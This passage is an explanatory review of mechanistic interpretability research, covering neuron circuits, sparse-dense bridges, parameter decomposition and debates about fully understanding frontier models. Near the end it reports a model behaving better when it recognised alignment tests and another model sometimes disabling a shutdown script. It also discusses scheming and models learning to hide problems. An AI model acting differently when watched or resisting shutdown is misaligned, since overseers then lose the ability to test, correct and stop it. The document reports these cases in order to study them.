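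where m_none is the difference when every neuron is set to its average. If the full model gives 5, the circuit 4.6 and the averaged model 1, faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, which removes only the circuit and should leave a score near zero.

Earlier studies had treated the MLP's output as its neurons. The last matrix in the block, the down-projection, adds that output to the residual stream, and each number in it mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations just before the down-projection. The nonlinear function acts on each of these separately, which encourages features to align with individual activations. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

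They also changed how they chose the neurons. A neuron's score is

Δv · ∂m/∂v,

where Δv is the difference in its activation between a sentence and a version with the subject's number switched, and ∂m/∂v is how fast m changes with the activation. If a neuron's activation is 3 for the plural and 1 for the singular, and each unit adds 0.2 to m, it scores 0.4. In a deep network the second factor can change sharply from one point to the next. The standard remedy, integrated gradients, averages it over a series of steps between the two activations, which is slow and still noisy. The new method, RelP, holds the normalisation, the attention patterns and part of each neuron's nonlinear function at their current values, which makes the calculation smooth and needs only one pass. Arora and colleagues used this simplification only to rank the neurons, and tested the circuits in the original model.

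With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests, and the circuits were as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features.

The neurons in a small circuit can still be hard to interpret. A neuron that responds to both plural subjects and JavaScript can work as a plural detector in sentences without code. Arora and colleagues didn't check whether each of the 200 neurons had one meaning across ordinary text. Their sentences also come from four simple templates. If the average activations come from the same sentences, as the notation suggests, then setting a neuron to its average preserves whatever those sentences have in common. The 200 neurons would then account for the choice between singular and plural, but not for how the model recognises that a verb comes next.

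The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the team needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80 per cent. The string-closing circuit in OpenAI's sparse model had nine connections. The count of 200 also leaves out attention, which has to carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural forward to the verb.

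For the question about Dallas, the method found 257 important neurons in a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Turning down a single neuron in layer 23 changed the answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 similar questions.

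These interventions show that some neurons in a dense model have clear roles that affect its answers. The groups also match those Anthropic found with a transcoder in a different model, which makes it less likely that they are artifacts of either method. But the other 234 neurons in the circuit remain unexplained, and Arora and colleagues say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

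### Bridges between a sparse and a dense model

Gao and colleagues instead trained a weight-sparse model to imitate a dense one layer by layer. They connected the two with bridges, which translate between the models' activations before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that does the reverse.

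Training pushes the translations to be accurate in both directions. It also runs hybrids, in which a bridge passes activations from one model to the other partway through, and requires their predictions to match the dense model's. This second requirement matters because two models can make the same predictions in different ways. If the sparse model can take over after any block, its activations at that point must contain what the later dense layers would have used.

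The team tested this on a four-layer dense model of Python code and its four-layer sparse counterpart. For the string-closing task, they chose a channel in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quote, changed the channel to the value it takes for a single quote, and sent the change through the bridge to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply.

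In the second test, the dense model had to predict a new line after `return True`, whereas `while True` needs a colon. A channel in another sparse partner is strongly negative on lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except", all of which end in a colon. Setting this channel to its value for `while True` made the dense model more likely to predict a colon, though the effect was weaker.

Both tests suggest that a readable channel in the sparse model corresponds to a direction that the dense model uses. They don't show that the dense model uses a similar circuit to compute the quote type. The bridges were trained to match activations, so they could find the right direction even if the two models compute it differently. Gao and colleagues also chose both channels by hand, from circuits found with the pruning method that Drori later questioned. They describe the results as preliminary.

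Bridges don't avoid the compute needed for sparse training either, because someone still has to train the sparse model. Gao and colleagues suggest saving compute by training it only on text related to one important behaviour, such as deception or refusing a request. That would give a readable account of a narrow part of a large model, but they haven't tried it.

### Splitting the weights themselves

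Parameter decomposition is the approach behind the circuits of 6 and 150 pieces described earlier. It writes each weight matrix as a sum,

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ,

where piece c reads the direction v_c from its input and writes the direction u_c to its output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the pieces can separate computations that overlap in superposition.

Many different sums give the same matrix, so the method needs rules for choosing one. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets three: the pieces must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple. Braun and colleagues strengthened the second rule by requiring that the unneeded pieces can be switched off in any combination, including the most damaging one an adversary can find. This rules out the lookup-table solution available to transcoders.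 If the method split one piece into many specialised copies and marked only one as needed, switching the others back on would add their outputs and ruin the prediction. When the team quadrupled the available pieces, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000.

The main results come from decomposing all 24 attention and MLP matrices in a four-layer model. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and each token needed about 205 of them. When an odd example was mixed in with inputs that activated the same piece, a language model could pick it out about as well as it could for ordinary transcoder features. A piece can also span several attention heads, a case that dictionaries handle poorly. For example, one piece of a query matrix and one piece of a key matrix together make several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the query piece greatly reduces that attention.

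The decomposition isn't an exact account of the model. With all the pieces switched on, the loss is 2.72, close to the original model's 2.71. With only the pieces marked as needed, the loss is at least 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12 per cent of its training compute. A short adversarial search changed the predictions moderately, but a search eight times as long made them unrecognisable. Braun and colleagues don't think a decomposition should have to survive every such attack, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

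They also tried editing the model by hand. They found a component that was active after the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed its output direction to promote the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, with little other change. A standard fine-tuning method with 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, and they say they chose an unusually favourable case. Still, predicting what a change to the weights will do is a stricter test of understanding than writing a plausible label.

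### Reaching larger models

When they announced the work, Braun and colleagues wrote that parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about", but two later studies had trouble with their method on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) used it to split one matrix in each of three models into pieces. A language model was then shown five inputs, four of which activated a piece, and had to pick the one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.2. The method scored 0.37 on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, but only 0.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B.

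Cao and colleagues think the problem is that the method judges pieces largely by their effect on the model's final output. In a deep model, that signal has to travel back through many layers to reach the matrix. Their alternative compares the pieces' combined output with the matrix's output. It also ties each piece to one feature of the residual stream, so the piece is active only when the feature is. The alternative scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57 on the same three models. In Qwen-3-8B, removing pieces linked to a chosen feature affected that feature, relative to others, 6.7 times as much as removing random pieces did.

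Cao and colleagues achieved this improvement with a weaker check, leaving out the requirement that unneeded pieces can be switched off in any combination because adding it gave mixed or worse results. Their pieces are easier to label, but we can't tell whether they would pass the tests that exposed misleading circuits in smaller models. The comparison also isn't entirely fair to the original method, which Braun and colleagues designed to decompose a whole model at once. On Qwen-3-8B, a form of ordinary transcoder scored 0.60, so the advantage over dictionaries isn't consistent.

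Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, come closest to the original hope of turning dense weights into sparse ones. They replace a matrix W with the product of two matrices, A and B, and limit the total number of nonzero weights in the two. The values are chosen to minimise

E‖hW − hAB‖²,

where h is the input to the matrix on real text, so accuracy matters most for the inputs the model actually receives. Between A and B lies a row of new units. Each reads from some of the original inputs and writes to some of the original outputs, much like a neuron in a weight-sparse model, though without a nonlinear function.

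The method needs less than 1 per cent of the data used to train a comparable transcoder. Yan and colleagues applied it to single matrices in models up to Qwen3.5-27B, and the resulting circuits for simple language tasks had fewer connections than those from transcoders of equal accuracy. They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small. After they trained the nonzero weights further, the model's loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they trained from scratch with about the same number of nonzero weights. The conversion took 21 million tokens, while training from scratch took 2.9 billion.

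But the converted model is only mildly sparse. It has 26.8 million nonzero weights, about a third as many as the dense matrices it replaces, whereas OpenAI's sparsest models keep one in a thousand. At the converted model's density, the GPT-2 Small matrix that connects 3,072 neurons to a residual stream of 768 numbers would keep about 750,000 weights, or about a thousand for each of roughly 768 new units. That is far too many to trace by hand. Yan and colleagues looked at six high-ranking units in a circuit for comparing numbers and found that four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. Some units also interact strongly, and they caution against assuming that each unit is independent or has one meaning.

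Both teams show that parameter decomposition can be applied to one matrix in a model with billions of parameters. When they decomposed every attention and MLP matrix together, neither used a model larger than GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Errors in one matrix change the inputs to the next, so success with single matrices doesn't guarantee success with all of them together. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, the loss was 3.90 before the extra training.

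Scale may not be the only difficulty. A reader replying to Braun and colleagues' announcement pointed out that their method depends on each piece being needed for only a small share of tokens, as is the case for closing brackets and completing emoticons. The reader guessed that the circuits people most need to understand, such as one for avoiding detection while deceiving someone, would be active on many more tokens once training had made a model rely on them.

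## Would readable parts add up to an understood frontier model?

Readable parts alone would not be enough to understand a whole frontier model. Researchers would also need to know how the parts work together across many layers and on every task the model can do. Most experiments hold both the layers and the task fixed. Researchers disagree about whether a complete account of a large model is possible, and about whether anyone needs one.

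### How errors build up with depth

A circuit explanation is a chain of steps, such as "this neuron detects a quotation mark" and "this head copies its type to the end of the string". Suppose each step has a 98 per cent chance of being right and the explanation fails if any step is wrong. If the errors are independent, a five-step explanation has a 90 per cent chance of being right (0.98⁵) and an 80-step one has a 20 per cent chance (0.98⁸⁰). For an 80-step explanation to reach 90 per cent, each step would need a 99.87 per cent chance of being right.

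Real circuits may not be that fragile. A circuit in an 80-layer model needn't use every layer, and redundant pathways can make up for an error. But redundancy also makes each step harder to check. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later head adds 2.5 only when the first is missing. Removing the first head lowers the score by just 0.5, so that head looks unimportant. Researchers call this self-repair, and a deeper network has more later layers where it can happen. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind list it among the reasons that complete reverse-engineering still seems far off.

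Barez and colleagues point out that, in a mixture-of-experts model, changing an activation in one layer can change which experts the router picks in later layers. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the activation from the effect of using different experts.

Language models also feed each token they write back in as input for the next. In a 1,000-token answer from an 80-layer model, a signal can pass through up to 80,000 layers in sequence. People can read the text written along the way, which helps them understand the computation. OpenAI finds that the written reasoning of current models is informative about problems such as deception, but warns that this may not last.

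### How behaviours combine

If every behaviour had a separate circuit, a full description of the model would grow in proportion to the number of behaviours. It would grow more slowly if circuits shared parts, and faster if they affected one another. Gao and colleagues studied 20 coding tasks, whose circuits could interact in 190 pairs. With 1,000 tasks, there would be 499,500 pairs.

A Python list can contain a string with an opening bracket inside it. Partway through that string, the string circuit favours a closing quotation mark, while the bracket circuit may favour a closing bracket. Gao and colleagues pruned their model separately for each task, so a reader can't tell from either explanation which circuit would determine the output. Someone could work this out by hand for one pair of circuits, but not for half a million.

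Reuse shortens the description only if a part does the same job everywhere. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. A commenter on Leo Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) worried more generally that each small region of the data might have a valid explanation, but that no single explanation would cover them all. Researchers could then explain any behaviour they chose and still fail to predict what happens when two behaviours interact.

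The behaviours that matter most for safety are also unlikely to come from small circuits. When Gao and colleagues announced their sparse models, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to things such as a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply.

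### Multiple-choice questions in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tested circuit analysis on a much larger and deeper model, the 80-layer, 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* examines how the model answers multiple-choice questions by giving the letter of the right answer, from A to D. Only this version, the largest, could do the task. It scored 68 per cent, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26 per cent, about the same as guessing.

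Once the normalisation is fixed, each letter's score is a sum of contributions from all the attention heads and MLP blocks, so the team could calculate how much each component favoured the right letter over the average of the four letters. Chinchilla has 5,200 of these components, and 45 of them (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) supplied 80 per cent of the total positive contribution. The team then ran the model on one question but gave these 45 components the outputs they had produced on a different question. The model mostly chose the letter that was right for the different question, so the 45 components largely determine the choice.

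Some of the heads attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy its letter. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that these heads select the label by its position in the list, so if the second answer is right, a head's query would match the key on the second label. They found that three dimensions of the queries and keys were enough to reproduce the heads' effect on ordinary questions.

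To test the guess, they changed the prompts. Using semicolons instead of line breaks made no significant difference, and neither did removing the introduction. But when they replaced A to D with random letters, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so part of what these heads use is specific to the letters A to D. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

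Lieberum and colleagues also found effects they couldn't explain. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much less effect when the team swapped their outputs and let the later layers respond. The team suspects that later layers reduce scores that are too strong, but didn't test this.

The study shows that standard methods can locate important components in an 80-layer model, but it is much weaker evidence that people can understand such a model. The team treated each MLP block as a single unit and did not interpret individual neurons. They studied only how Chinchilla turns the right answer into a letter, not how it determines which answer is right. Even for this narrow step, their account of what the attention heads represent was incomplete.

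Later work was more detailed, but it covered either smaller models, as with the neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, or one prompt at a time, as with Anthropic's attribution graphs. Barez and colleagues report that training the cross-layer transcoders used to build such graphs can already take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters.

### How long would it take by hand?

Gao writes that a researcher can often understand a sparse circuit fully in about a day. The string-closing circuit has two MLP neurons, and a dense model with 30 billion parameters has about 2 million. As a rough estimate, if each day's work explained two new neurons, one person would need a million working days, or about 4,500 years, to cover the dense model. A team of 500 would need nine years for that model and more than a thousand for Kimi K3, which has 254 million neurons.

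The estimate optimistically assumes that dense circuits are no harder to understand than sparse ones and that each neuron has only one role. It also leaves out attention and interactions between circuits. But it may greatly underestimate how fast researchers would work, because they would recognise a pattern at once after seeing it many times. At 100 neurons a day, the team of 500 would finish the smaller model in 40 working days. The answer therefore depends mostly on how often the same patterns recur in a large model, which nobody has measured.

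### What automation changes

Language models have made it affordable to label every neuron in a model. At the rate EleutherAI estimated for GPT-2 features, labelling 2 million neurons would cost about $1,700, and labelling all of Kimi K3's about $220,000. The real costs would be higher because models larger than GPT-2 cost more to run.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. In the Rosetta-neuron study, GPT-5.4's predictions about vision neurons were right only 79 per cent of the time. Even if future labels were right 90 per cent of the time, a model with 2 million neurons would have 200,000 wrong labels. If errors are independent, a 12-neuron circuit would have all its labels right only 28 per cent of the time.

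Errors may not be independent, though. Barez and colleagues warn that one labelling model can repeat the same mistake across everything it examines and may report mainly positive results. They suggest that experts check a random sample, such as 5 per cent. For 2 million neurons, that is 100,000 labels. At five minutes per label, one person would need nearly five years to check them. The sample would give a good estimate of the overall error rate, but it wouldn't identify the wrong labels among the other 1.9 million.

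Some automated systems now go beyond labelling and write explanations of whole circuits, while others work as agents that choose their own tools and experiments. If agents could reliably do the day's work of tracing a circuit, the estimate above would become a question of computing cost. So far, however, access to a model's internals has not clearly helped them. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which agents gained no clear advantage from activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

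### The case for aiming at full understanding

Gao, first author of OpenAI's weight-sparse study, argues for complete understanding by comparing two ways of fixing software. A programmer can print a few values and guess from them what is wrong, or use a debugger, which shows the program's internal state and often reveals several false assumptions at once. Similarly, a model's behaviour alone gives only a few clues about whether it is scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). Gao also expects future AI to differ a lot from today's models, and developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know whether it will still work then.

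Gao points to progress since 2022, when researchers described the circuit GPT-2 uses to identify who receives something in a sentence. That circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the MLPs. The sparse models do tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favors the newer work, because the earlier team had to explain an existing model, while Gao and colleagues trained theirs to be readable. Drori's results also raise doubts about how well the small circuits match the full network.

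Gao says that every current method scores "precisely zero" by the strictest standards. One demanding test replaces a model's real activations with those predicted from written explanations, and checks whether the model still performs as well. Gao plans to make progress on looser tests, tighten them over time and aim first for a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Its recurring patterns could then make GPT-2 easier to interpret. Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible.

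A commenter on the essay argues that fully understanding a frontier model is impossible, because models absorb more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because to be certain of an answer, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. The commenter still wants the research to continue, since it may produce useful tools, but doubts that it should promise a complete understanding.

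### Are large networks too complex to reduce?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott go further in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare large networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict from pressure and temperature instead of tracking every molecule. They doubt anyone could compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough to grasp, and argue that if someone could, the model itself could probably be much smaller. A shorter account would have to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

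This is a serious objection to explaining a whole model in a few pages, but an explanation could also be a long reference work. Programmers repair operating systems by reading the relevant part of the source code, though none of them keeps all of it in mind. That works because engineers divide programs into modules that interact in limited ways. There is little evidence on whether trained networks divide up as neatly, which is the question about combined behaviours again. Networks are easier to study than the weather in one respect, because researchers can record every number in a network and rerun it with any one changed.

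Short explanations can sometimes account for rare cases. Gao and colleagues used their simple account of the bracket circuit to predict its mistakes on long lists. But that task was very simple, and OpenAI says its explanations for harder tasks are only partial.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record, describing its returns as roughly nonexistent. They cite the Chinchilla study, saying that the components did worse after slight changes to the format. The components did do worse when the answer labels changed, but not when the punctuation changed. Potts (2025) disagrees about the record in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, saying that the number of success stories is rising fast.

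As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which finds patterns across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then monitors or adjusts them. This method uses the model's internals without interpreting individual neurons or circuits. They note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that individual components matter less than their organisation.

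### What developers do with frontier models

Nanda and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion without ruling out full understanding. Their team at Google DeepMind moved away from complete reverse-engineering because progress had been disappointing and few existing methods work well on long reasoning and agents. They also see no sign that inherently interpretable models will become efficient enough for the frontier, where sparse weights would require much more compute. They now choose problems relevant to safety, try the simplest methods first and judge each method by whether it solves a measurable task.

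Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to zero, partly because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

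The direction came from the difference in activations between just two contrasting prompts, and it worked at least as well as features from sparse autoencoders. Using it takes about as much understanding of the model as reading one unit. The researchers had to know roughly what a single direction represented and check that changing it had an effect, but they didn't need to know how the model recognises a test or how that recognition changes its behaviour.

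That gap leaves some doubt about the result. According to Nanda and colleagues, several other directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested without making it misbehave more. The researchers therefore had to work out whether the 8 per cent reflected how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test or was partly a side effect of the change. A circuit-level explanation could help answer that question.

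Other investigations don't examine the model's internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Nanda's team read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused about whether to finish its task first. After they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that demanding a practical payoff within about ten years steers people away from important science, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. A commenter on Gao's essay warns that if developers train a model until a simple warning signal disappears, the model may only learn to hide the problem. A fuller understanding might let developers correct the cause.

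### What a partial reading can support

Barez and colleagues (2026) still use the Sonnet 4.5 case as a representative example of the pragmatic approach, which they rate as easy to scale and moderately robust against a deceptive model. They rate the ambitious approach as hard to scale but highly robust, and automated interpretation as moderately scalable but weak against deception. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and the high robustness rating for the ambitious approach describes what it would offer if it succeeded.

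Even a careful explanation of a tiny network can be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe small networks trained on group operations, a generalisation of arithmetic. In 2023 researchers published an account of the algorithm these networks had learned. In 2024 a second team argued that this account was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both had gaps and offered a broader one. Each team could examine the whole network, which no one can do with a frontier model.

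Barez and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state how much of a model they examined. A search limited to the connections with the highest attribution scores can support the claim that those connections contain no deception circuit, but not that the whole model has none. They recommend using interpretability alongside behavioural tests and other safeguards. They would generally let developers release models without complete transparency, except for high-stakes uses. They add that researchers have done little to test the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer.
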